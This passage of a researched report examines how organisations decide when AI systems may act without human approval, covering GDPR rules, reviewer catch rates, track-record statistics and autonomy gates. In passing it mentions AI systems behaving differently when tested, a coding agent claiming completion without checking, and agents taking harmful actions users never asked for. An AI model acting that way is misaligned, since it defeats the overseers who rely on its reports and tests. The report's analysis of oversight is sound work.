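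Approval rates also leave out requests that people have chosen not to see. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

People also struggle when they set permissions in advance. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 participants to decide what data an imaginary assistant could share. Participants often allowed too much or too little.

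### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Some rights under European law depend on whether a person's involvement in a decision counts. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The first condition tests supervision and the second tests consequence. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the article as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as when a contract makes the decision necessary or the person explicitly consents.

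Software that files a customer's message without help meets the supervision test but usually not the consequence test. A refused mortgage meets the consequence test, but Article 22 doesn't apply if an officer really decided the case. The GDPR protects people, not companies, so it would cover System B's loans to sole traders but not to corporations.

The GDPR's rule on decisions based "solely" on automated processing seems to leave a loophole, since a company could hire someone to click "approve". EU data protection authorities tried to close it in guidelines revised in 2018, which require meaningful oversight, not a token gesture, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

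In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a credit agency that sells lenders scores for how likely people are to repay. After a bank refused a woman a loan, SCHUFA cited trade secrecy and declined to disclose which factors had gone into her score and how it had weighted them. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases.

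The court reasoned partly that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. Under the ruling, therefore, a formal power to refuse doesn't always make a decision supervised. But the ruling's test is how heavily the lender relies on the score, which doesn't measure how many wrong scores the lender catches. A bank could rely heavily on a score because its staff had checked it carefully and found it sound. It is also less clear how far the ruling applies when one bank both calculates a score and employs the officer who reads it.

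Article 22 may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that under the proposal the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) later found that the member states' first compromise text appeared to have dropped that change.

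A later draft from the Council of the EU (2026), dated May, kept a narrower clarification that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This affects when a company may automate, but not how much a person must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated.

EU member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White, talks can begin only once the European Parliament has its own position (*EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). A draft by two of Parliament's committees, reported in June, largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). In mid-November, Turki's *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon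 Be Harder to Uncover* (2026) still described the GDPR changes as proposals.

### The effective unsupervised share

A court can decide case by case whether a reviewer's role was meaningful, but a bank that wants to predict its losses needs a number. Let $u$ be the unsupervised share, $c$ the catch rate, $N$ the number of decisions and $p$ the chance that one is wrong. All $Nup$ errors among the unsupervised decisions take effect. Of the $N(1-u)p$ errors among the reviewed decisions, reviewers miss the fraction $1-c$. Dividing the errors that take effect by all $Np$ errors gives the effective unsupervised share:

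$$U_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Nup + N(1-u)p(1-c)}{Np} = u + (1-u)(1-c)$$

The unsupervised share of decisions can be adjusted for how many errors reviewers catch. If errors are equally common in reviewed and unreviewed decisions, the adjusted figure is the share of the system's errors that nobody catches. It equals the share of decisions that nobody reviews if reviewers catch every error, and rises to 100% if they catch none, however many approvals are on record.

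System B decides 2,000 of its 10,000 monthly loans alone, or 20%. If the officers who review the rest catch 60% of errors, the effective share decided alone is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.40, or 52%. At an error rate of one in 200, the 8,000 reviewed loans contain 40 bad ones. Officers stop 24 of them, and the other 16 cost the bank $320,000 at $20,000 each. That is more than the $200,000 the bank expects to lose on the loans that nobody reviews.

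| Catch rate | Effective unsupervised share | Bad loans that officers approve | Loss on reviewed loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 0 | $0 |
| 75% | 40% | 10 | $200,000 |
| 60% | 52% | 16 | $320,000 |
| 13.6% (average in Anthropic's test) | 89% | about 35 | about $690,000 |
| 0% | 100% | 40 | $800,000 |

Reviewed loans cost the bank more than unreviewed ones whenever officers catch less than 75% of errors. The real losses would probably be higher than the table shows, because officers handle the largest loans. In the earlier breakdown, 6,400 of System B's 8,000 loans could each lose the bank more than $50,000. At a 60% catch rate, officers would miss about 13 bad loans in that group, costing the bank at least $640,000.

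The catch rate also changes which reviews are worth paying for. A $100 review that catches every bad loan is worth its cost if a bad loan would lose the bank at least $20,000. If the review catches only 60% of bad loans, that minimum loss rises to about $33,000.

Extra reviews can even make oversight less effective. Under the limits the bank was considering, officers would approve another 750 loans a month, about four of them bad. If the added work cut their catch rate from 60% to below about 55%, they would stop fewer bad loans than before, even though the ordinary unsupervised share would fall from 20% to 12.5%.

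A bank should judge its loan officers by how many good loans they refuse as well as how many bad ones they catch, since an officer who refused every loan would catch every bad one. Anthropic reported both kinds of mistake for an earlier version of its automated check, which blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in a sample of 10,000.

### Planting known errors

The bank can't calculate its catch rate from its logs, which record the errors that officers stopped but not the ones they missed. A second officer could recheck approved loans, but if the bank's catch rate is 60%, they would find fewer than two bad loans in 800 on average.

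Planting errors is much more efficient. The bank prepares loan files with a known fault, such as an income that the payslips don't support, mixes them into the officers' normal work and counts how many the officers refuse. Airport security managers similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. If officers refuse 60 of 100 planted files, the true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. If they refuse 12 of 20, the range is roughly 40% to 80%.

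The result applies only to the kind of error the bank plants. If those errors are obvious, reviewers will look better than they are. The commands in Anthropic's test were clearly dangerous, and its automated check missed 11% of them. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the check missed 17%. In the cases it missed, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. That sample is small, but it includes the ambiguous cases that tests with planted errors tend to leave out.

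Planting many errors can also distort the measurement, because officers who keep finding faults may look harder. A hundred planted files in one month would raise the share of bad files they review from 0.5% to about 1.7%. Spreading the files over five months would affect the officers less, but the bank would wait longer for a result and might miss a decline in the meantime.

The test must not cause the harm it is meant to detect. Anthropic changed only the text testers saw, so approving a dangerous command did not run it. A bank can block payment on its planted files. A hospital would find it harder to test safely, because a false recommendation in a real patient's record could lead to the wrong treatment. It could use old or invented cases in a separate session, but doctors who know they are being tested may concentrate more than they would on a busy ward.

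Testing a bank's officers in secret is also a problem, because they would be doing their jobs, whereas Anthropic's testers had signed up for a study. The bank could tell its officers that some files are false without saying which. This would probably make them more careful, which is no drawback if the bank keeps planting files permanently, because the test then matches normal conditions. But if the bank punishes officers for each miss, they may protect themselves by refusing doubtful loans, and some creditworthy borrowers will be turned down.

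### Monitoring instead of approval

Defenders of live monitoring reply that approving every step is often a poor use of a person's attention. Someone who approves 200 commands sees each one for a few seconds, while someone who watches the work as a whole can notice that the agent has misunderstood the job and stop it. Anthropic's earlier study of usage found that experienced Claude Code users approve fewer steps but interrupt more often, which suggests that they work this way.

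Decisions that a person monitors without approving first count as unsupervised. Monitoring still does better than approval if the watcher stops a larger share of errors before they do damage than an approver would have refused. If approvers who have already answered 50 requests catch only 5% of errors, a watcher does better by stopping more than 5% in time.

Auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code replaces routine manual approvals with an automated check that blocks risky actions. Claude Code returns to manual approvals after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, so the comparison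 doesn't prove that the mode caused the difference.

Neither result shows how well people monitor agents. The planted-error test compared human approvers with software, so it didn't measure how often a person watching an agent work catches its errors. People may monitor them poorly, because operators become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention, and developers often let an agent run so that they can do something else.

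Monitoring also works only if there is time to intervene, and a wire transfer may leave none. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves. A team that follows this advice would have few actions to approve, so it could take the time to read each one.

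## A record of past decisions as grounds for more autonomy

Officers who review System B's loans before they go out also build a record of how often the system was wrong. Suppose they refuse 40 of the first 1,000 loans it proposes, 12 of the next 1,000 and none of the 1,000 after that. Many managers would then let the system approve some loans alone, just as they would stop countersigning a junior officer's files after a few good months.

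Making systems earn autonomy in this way is useful because the bank collects evidence from real work while someone can still stop the bad loans. But the comparison with the junior officer is a little misleading. The bank knows a great deal about how trained people go wrong but much less about how a new system does, and in a bad month the system may handle 10,000 loans, far more than an officer could approve. The bank therefore needs to work out how much it can infer from a good record.

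### A rule for promotion

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, set out an unusually explicit rule for promoting a system to a stage with more autonomy. They apply it to each of an agent's skills separately, so an agent that has earned the right to send invoices alone still can't answer complaints alone. For each skill, the agent begins by only observing people at work. It then writes drafts in an isolated sandbox, and a person reviews all of them. Next, it produces work that takes effect only after a person approves it. Finally, it acts alone, and a person steps in only for exceptions.

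The rule divides the agent's work into windows, each containing the same number of consecutive outputs. If $c(x)$ is 1 when a person had to correct output $x$ and 0 otherwise, the correction rate for a window $W$ is:

$$\rho(W) = \frac{1}{|W|} \sum_{x \in W} c(x)$$

A person can move the agent from observing to the sandbox without any test. After that, each promotion has these conditions:

- The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
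- The correction rate is no higher than a fixed ceiling.
- If the organisation has a validated way to score quality, a set proportion of the outputs in the window reach a minimum score.
- A person authorises the promotion, and the system keeps a record of this.

A hypothetical agent drafts replies to customers in windows of 50, and the company sets the ceiling at 8%.

| Window | Corrections | Correction rate | Three windows earlier | Eligible for promotion? |
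|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 24% | – | No |
| 2 | 9 | 18% | – | No |
| 3 | 7 | 14% | – | No |
| 4 | 5 | 10% | 24% | No, above the ceiling |
| 5 | 3 | 6% | 18% | Yes, if a person agrees |

Demotion to a stage with less autonomy happens automatically when the agent's correction rate rises above a limit, or when its inputs look too unlike those it has handled before. The agent then has to meet all the conditions again and get a new authorisation. It makes sense for demotion to be easier than promotion, because a mistaken demotion only wastes reviewers' time rather than letting errors through, as a mistaken promotion does.

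The weakest part of the rule is the requirement to improve. An agent that has never needed a correction can't improve on zero, so on a literal reading it could never qualify. An agent that isn't improving, however, will often pass by luck. If its true correction rate stays at 6%, a window of 50 will have fewer corrections than the one three windows earlier about 41% of the time. The rule therefore has to rely mostly on the ceiling, and the company could reasonably drop the improvement test for agents that are already well below it.

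Automatic demotion can also miss an agent that gets worse. Once the agent acts alone, people look at fewer of its outputs and so correct fewer, which can keep the correction rate low. The check for unfamiliar inputs doesn't depend on reviewers, but it won't catch an agent that fails on familiar ones. Weber and Taneja recommend planting occasional errors to check that reviewers are still paying attention.

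Weber and Taneja's pilot tested the quality of a language model's answers, not whether the promotion rule is safe. The model answered 40 to 60 prompts in each arm, and another model scored the answers from 0 to 1 on six qualities, such as whether the advice was grounded in approved sources. The average score was 0.717 when the model could only look things up in an expert's documents, and 0.957 when it had structured guidance based on the expert's methods. When the prompts moved to a new topic, the average fell to 0.930 and the score for giving a clear next step fell to 0.770, but a different way of generating answers brought the average back to 0.957. The results suggest that software can detect and repair a fall in quality, though Weber and Taneja give no confidence intervals.

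### How much a clean record proves

Suppose officers have reviewed $n$ decisions and found nothing wrong. If each decision has the same chance $p$ of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The failure bound is the highest failure rate still compatible, at a stated confidence, with the failures observed so far. At 95% confidence, it is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

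$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A single error raises the bound to about $4.7/n$.

| Cases reviewed | Failure bound with no errors | Failure bound with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.38% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.05% |

A record of 250 clean cases is too short to rule out a true error rate of 1.2%, though the rate may be far lower. At 10,000 decisions a month, a 1.2% rate would mean 120 errors a month. The agent that drafted customer replies did worse in its final window, with three corrections in 50, and its true correction rate could be nearly 15%.

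These figures assume that the bank decided in advance which cases would count. A system with an error rate of 1.2% has a 5% chance of passing any one batch of 250 cases, but if the bank starts again after every failed batch, the system has a 64% chance of passing within 20 batches. The figures also assume that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 60%, the upper bound on the error rate after 250 cases with no reported errors is 2%.

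### Matching the evidence to the stakes

An error rate of 1.2% might be fine for sorting messages and terrible for approving loans. Let $H$ be the cost of an error and $L$ the expected loss per decision that the bank is willing to accept. The bank needs $p \times H$ to be at most $L$, so the error rate must be no higher than $L/H$. Setting the failure bound equal to that rate gives the number of clean cases required:

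$$n \approx \frac{3H}{L}$$

Suppose the bank accepts an expected loss of $1 per decision. A misfiled message costs $5, so System A needs about 15 error-free cases. A bad loan costs $20,000, so System B needs about 60,000. At 10,000 loans a month, officers would have to review every loan for six months. At $100 a review, that would cost $6 million.

System B would not get that far. It gets one loan in 200 wrong, so officers who read the files properly would probably find a mistake within the first few hundred. It should fail, because it loses an average of $100 per loan, a hundred times what the bank accepts. System A should pass, because it loses an average of only 10 cents per message, but with an error rate of 2% it has only a 74% chance of getting 15 clean cases in a row.

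A limit of $1 may be too strict for loans, which can earn the bank hundreds of dollars each. If the bank accepted a loss of $100 per loan, which is what a review costs, 600 clean cases would be enough. System B's error rate is exactly at that limit, so it would have a 5% chance of passing. A system would need an error rate about 28 times lower than the limit to have a 90% chance. Requiring a clean record therefore excludes many systems that are good enough. The bank could instead check about 950 cases and allow one error, which gives the same protection.

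The calculation is valid only if errors are independent and conditions stay the same. Suppose 250 loan files are really 50 groups of five nearly identical files. If the system handles one file in a group correctly, it will almost certainly handle the other four correctly too. The record then provides about as much evidence as 50 independent cases, and the failure bound is about 6% instead of 1.2%. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) study such records with a model in which one failure can change the chance that the next run also fails.

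### 275 million miles

The best-known calculation of this kind comes from Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, who asked in 2016 how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to travel without a death, 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years, according to a passage from the report quoted in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. Paddock told Fortune (2016) that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles at the time.

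Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Waymo says that is still too few miles to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths. The 275 million figure applies only if there are no deaths, including deaths in crashes caused by someone else. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

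Injury rates take less driving to assess because injuries are much more common. RAND put the human rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so fewer than 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a system matches it. Waymo's cars do have injury crashes, but they have driven far enough to compare their injury rate directly with the human rate.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the latest peer-reviewed comparison found for this report. It is Waymo's own research, but it uses public crash reports. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund.

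| | Driverless miles | Comparison group | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million, to January 2025 | Human drivers of similar vehicles on similar roads in the same places | Significantly fewer crashes with any injury, a suspected serious injury or an airbag deployment |
| IIHS | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | Human drivers in the same places | 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police, 81% fewer injury crashes |
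| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Human drivers in the same cities, adjusted for where Waymo drives | 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, 82% fewer with any injury |

Kusano and colleagues also divided the crashes into 11 types and found none in which Waymo did significantly worse. The largest reduction was at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. The overall reduction in suspected serious injuries was 85%, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. In Waymo's newer data, its cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate.

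Comparing Waymo fairly with human drivers takes a lot of judgement. Until a federal reporting rule changed in 2025, Waymo had to report scrapes that a human driver would never mention to the police. IIHS's researchers therefore kept only the crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a reasonable person would have reported, which left 64 in driverless operation. The results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, because other companies don't publish their driverless mileage.

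Overall, this is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets than human drivers do. But all of these miles were driverless, so they couldn't have been Waymo's grounds for removing the driver. Waymo says it makes that decision beforehand, using a separate safety case.

### Failures too rare to test for

Some software has to be far more reliable than a driver. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement that critical systems on airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

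Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. On their assumptions, the chance that it runs for another $t$ hours without failing is:

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has only a 50% chance of getting through the next 1,000. The observer would have to watch it run without a failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before giving even odds that it will run for another billion.

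In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) reached the same conclusion at NASA by asking how long a tester would wait to see one failure. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the wait is more than a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They found the same problem with software that has built-in backups, and kept that conclusion in the 1993 journal version, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

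Most AI decision systems don't need to be this reliable, and reviewing System B's 60,000 cases is expensive but possible. Shared faults are much harder to rule out. In the earlier example, a single fault made every unsupervised loan bad in one month out of 200 and cost the bank $40 million. To show with 95% confidence that such months are rarer than one in 200, the bank would need about 600 months without one, or 50 years. Reviewing more loans each month wouldn't help, because the fault affects all of them or none.

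Even if a system's errors keep falling, they may take too long to become rare enough. In ordinary software, the faults that cause the most failures tend to turn up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it helps less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% to under 0.1% over six versions. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after about 17 repairs, but finding the last fault would take 42 years, even with tests running a thousand times faster than normal use.

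The bank could also have two systems check each other. If each misses one error in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss only one in a million. However, Littlewood and Strigini report that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. The bank would need about 3 million test errors to show that the two systems together miss only one in a million, so adding a second system doesn't solve its original problem.

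### Starting from the most pessimistic assumption

All of these calculations use only the record. A bank usually knows more about a system, such as how its developers built it or how similar systems have performed. Bayesian methods can include this knowledge. An assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. But hardly anyone can justify a complete prior, and one that favors low failure rates can make a short record look convincing.

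Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, the method considers every prior that fits the statement and uses the one that gives the worst result. Suppose the assessor is willing to say only that, with probability $\theta$, the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$. The target is a higher rate, $b$. For a clean record, the worst prior puts all of $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $b$, so the assessor's confidence that the system meets the target after $n$ cases is at least:

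$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

System B's target is one error in 20,000. Suppose that, before any testing, the assessor has some confidence that the system makes at most one error in 100,000, which is five times better than the target.

| Confidence before testing | Clean cases needed for 95% confidence in the target |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 74,000 |
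| 70% | About 52,000 |
| 90% | About 19,000 |

Good evidence from outside the record can therefore cut the number of reviews the bank needs by two-thirds. Weak evidence doesn't reduce the number, and at 50% the bank needs more than the original 60,000. This is possible because 95% confidence means something different in each method. The simple bound limits how often a bad system would pass, while the Bayesian figure is the probability that this system is good. The assessor also needs a basis for the 90%, and a developer's assurance that its methods are excellent is a weak one.

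The same approach can support small steps toward autonomy. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe earlier work on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer deploys a system in stages and asks only whether it will get through a limited period ahead. After 10,000 clean loans, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 50% chance that the next 10,000 are all clean, but a 95% chance that the next 500 are. A bank that gives a system more autonomy for 500 loans at a time therefore relies on a much weaker prediction than one that does so permanently.

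Salako and Muhammad found that a record without enough detail can make software look safer than it is, even when assessors cautiously try to allow for what is missing. In their example, a monitor that can override a self-driving car makes 50,000 decisions, in which it intervenes twice without need and misses two real dangers. If the log shows only four failures, the assessor doesn't know how many were missed dangers. Weber and Taneja's correction rate has a similar weakness, since fixing a clumsy sentence and removing dangerous advice each count as one correction.

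### When past cases stop being a guide

An AI system rarely stays the same for 60,000 cases. Its developer may replace the underlying model, or the bank may rewrite its instructions, and either change could introduce errors that the old version never made. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce a program's reliability. The strict response is to start counting again after each change. If System B's model changed every month, its record would never exceed 10,000 cases, and the bank could show at best that the expected loss is below $6 per loan.

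That may be too strict when a developer has a long history of good updates, but even a long history is weaker evidence than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has produced good results $n$ times out of $n$, and we know nothing else, the chance that it does so again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten good updates, the next one still has a one-in-twelve chance of being bad. Salako and Muhammad cite methods for carrying over part of an old record, but these require independent reason to think that the new version is at least as good as the old one.

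Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, and says that splitting them by release would leave too few for reliable statistics. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the service's effect so far, but it doesn't show that next month's release is safe, which Waymo checks separately. The pooled results have at least been steady. Waymo (2026) reported almost the same reductions three months earlier, at 220 million miles, in an analysis that included Atlanta for the first time.

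New kinds of case can do as much damage as a new model. Suppose the bank starts lending to restaurants, which make up 2% of its loans, and System B gets one restaurant loan in ten wrong. That adds 20 bad loans a month, when the target of one in 20,000 allows one every two months. Nobody could have predicted this from the old record. Some AI systems also behave differently when they detect a test, and for those systems a clean test record is a poor guide to how they will act in real use.

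The cases in a record may also be easier than the ones a system faces after it is given more autonomy. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped. Waymo's crash comparison leaves out freeways and includes no city with much snow. So its record is a good reason to add cars in Phoenix but a much weaker reason to start a service in Minnesota in winter.

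Within a bank, the system itself may select which loans it decides. If System B refers the hardest 2,000 of every 10,000 loans to officers and makes no errors on the rest, its record supports keeping that arrangement. The record contains no evidence about how well System B would decide the hard loans, because it has never decided one. The bank could gather that evidence by having the system record how it would decide each hard loan before an officer does, then comparing the two decisions.

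This works only for loans that the officer approves, because the bank never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Salako and Muhammad describe the same problem with cars. If a monitor brakes and there is no crash, the safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Engineers can replay the scene in a simulator, though the answer then depends on the simulator. A bank has no simulator for borrowers, but it could approve a small random sample of the loans it would otherwise refuse, and accept the losses in order to learn how many are repaid.

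## Safety arguments, narrower permissions and permanent limits

The bank can't learn from System B's record how a new version of the model will behave, or how well the system would decide the loans it now refers to officers. It also can't rule out a fault that spoils every loan in a month without waiting 50 years. The bank could ask for a safety argument that covers what the record leaves out. It could reduce how much the system can lose, so that a short record is enough. Or it could decide that an officer will always approve certain loans, however good the record becomes.

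### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions, with evidence for each step. The writer starts with one overall claim and breaks it into smaller ones until a test, a record or an inspection can support each one. Waymo relies on a safety case when it decides to remove the driver from a car.

Suppose the bank wants System B to approve small loans alone. Its safety case might make four claims:

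| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| System B rarely approves a bad small loan | Officers' reviews of recent small loans | Most of the reviews were of large loans |
| Officers would have noticed its mistakes | Their catch rate on planted files | The planted faults were too obvious |
| An update won't make it worse | Tests on a fixed set of old loans before each release | The bank now lends to new kinds of borrower |
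| One fault can't bankrupt the bank | A monthly limit that the payment software enforces | System B can change the limit |

A track record supports only the claim about bad small loans. The other claims state the assumptions behind the failure bound. Writing them down also lets a sceptic challenge one without disputing the rest. A director who doubts the claim about updates could ask officers to review the first 500 loans after each new release.

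If a reviewer is 95% sure of each of the four claims, and the doubts are independent, they should be only about 81% sure that all four are true. A bigger problem is that the people who write a safety case usually want the system to be approved. The officials who misled Australia's Cabinet about Robodebt could have put the same false statement in a safety case. The bank therefore needs a reviewer who didn't build the system and can see the evidence directly.

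### Evidence that fits the new permission

A safety case can also go out of date. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes software, called ACCA, that keeps checking whether the evidence still supports an agent's permissions. The agent's owner sets an outer limit on those permissions. Within that limit, what the agent may do depends on the current evidence and the owner's policy.

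Evidence can stop counting in two ways. A test result is valid if it is authentic and hasn't expired. It is applicable if the agent and its surroundings still match the conditions of the test. If $E_t$ is all the evidence at time $t$ and $X_t$ is the state of the agent and its surroundings, the evidence that counts is:

$$E_t^{*} = \{\, e \in E_t : \text{Valid}(e,t) \text{ and } \text{Applicable}(e,X_t) \,\}$$

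Tests run on a model before an update may not apply to the updated version.

The rule for promotion compares what the agent could do before and after. Let $Q(A)$ be the set of requests that permissions $A$ allow:

$$Q(A_{\text{new}}) \setminus Q(A_{\text{old}}) \neq \varnothing \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the promotion conditions must hold}$$

The agent has to qualify if the new permissions allow even one request that the old ones didn't. A bank that raised System B's loan limit couldn't avoid the test by also barring it from lending to restaurants.

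The paper leaves the exact conditions to the owner's policy, but it suggests what they could include:

- The evidence applies to the agent as it will be after the change, and the agent can't vouch for itself.
- The agent has passed stress tests and tests in unfamiliar conditions, with no critical violations over a minimum period.
- Limits on the value of each action rise in steps.
- A person approves the promotion.

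The new permission lapses if the evidence for it expires or stops applying. Demotion may be faster than promotion, and a cooling-off period can stop an agent from switching back and forth between stages.

Weber and Taneja's rule, by contrast, is based mainly on how often people corrected the agent's earlier work. ACCA also takes into account whether that work resembles what the agent will do next. For example, trading successfully with imaginary money doesn't show how an agent will perform when its own orders move the price.

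The experiments tested much less than this. They used a trading agent, a simulated broker and an outer limit of $30,000 per order. In normal market conditions, the agent could place orders of up to $10,000 by itself. When the experimenter switched the market to conditions the agent hadn't been evaluated in, ACCA cut the limit to $1,000, ended live trading and required human approval. It restored the earlier permissions when the market returned to normal. In another test, a more risk-tolerant policy used the same evidence but allowed live trading to continue with a $5,000 limit, so the permissions depended on a judgement about risk as well as on the evidence.

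The permissions in these tests shrank and recovered, but no test promoted an agent gradually from a low starting point, so the promotion conditions are still only a proposal. The experimenter also told the software that the market had changed. In real use, something has to detect the change, and the old permissions stay in force until it does. The paper also concedes that an agent may behave better when it recognises a test, so evidence that is valid and applicable could still mislead.

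### Evidence gates for coding agents

Khan and Kumar (2026), two engineers at Intel, propose more specific requirements for agents that write software. Their paper, *Soei*, sets out five levels of autonomy and the evidence an agent must produce before it reaches each one.

| Level | What the agent may do | Evidence it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Suggest code for a person to apply | None |
| 1 | Edit files under a person's supervision | An accurate log of which edits succeeded, and a report of how much work it left unchecked |
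| 2 | Hand back finished edits without approval of each step | A check behind every claim of completion, or a flag where there is none, and no leaked passwords |
| 3 | Run several sessions and subagents that build on each other's work | A trace of every file version that passes between them, and checks behind at least 95% of completion claims on a reference set of tasks |
| 4 | Merge and deploy code unattended | Signed records of where each file came from, independent tests of finished tasks, a log that others can replay, and automatic demotion if results get worse |

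The order is sensible. At level 1 a person still checks the work, so honest reporting may be enough. At level 4 the code may go live without anyone else checking it, so the agent needs to pass tests that don't rely on its own reports.

Khan and Kumar measured how far current practice is from these gates, using 45 sessions in which one of them worked with a coding agent. Only 42% of the tasks that the agent marked complete after editing had any check between the edit and the claim of completion. About 23% of the exchanges in which it edited code ended with no check after the last edit. The 23% figure depends heavily on what counts as a check. It was 42% under their first set of rules, partly because those rules left out informal ways the agent tried out its own code.

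Khan and Kumar haven't tested the gates. Their prototype monitors an agent but can't promote, demote or block it. It also detects whether a check ran but not whether it passed, so an agent that ran a test and failed it would count as having verified its work. They list this as one of the first things to fix. Even with that fixed, most of the gates depend on how well the agent verifies its work, not on what the software controls, so a company would have to add its own stricter conditions for code that moves money.

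### Capping the cost of an error

An organisation that can't get good evidence that a system is safe can instead limit the harm its decisions could do. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) describe tasks partly by their criticality (how severe the consequences of failure are) and reversibility (how far the effects can be undone). Sending an email, unlike drafting one, is irreversible. They would give agents standing permission for routine, low-criticality tasks that are easy to reverse. For high-stakes tasks, an agent would get permission only when it needs it and only for as long as the task lasts, with human approval where appropriate. They would also cap the value of each transaction for agents that haven't yet earned trust.

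The number of clean cases required is about $3H/L$, so a cap that lowers the cost of an error, $H$, lowers that number in the same proportion. Suppose the bank again accepts an expected loss of $100 per loan, the cost of a review. System B gets one loan in 200 wrong.

| Loss on a bad loan | Highest acceptable error rate | Clean loans needed | Chance that System B passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 (no cap) | 0.5% | 600 | 5% |
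| At most $5,000 | 2% | 150 | 47% |
| At most $1,000 | 10% | 30 | 86% |

With the $5,000 cap, the bank needs a quarter of the evidence, and System B is much more likely to pass even though it hasn't improved. It doesn't need to, because mistakes on small loans cost less than the reviews that would prevent them.

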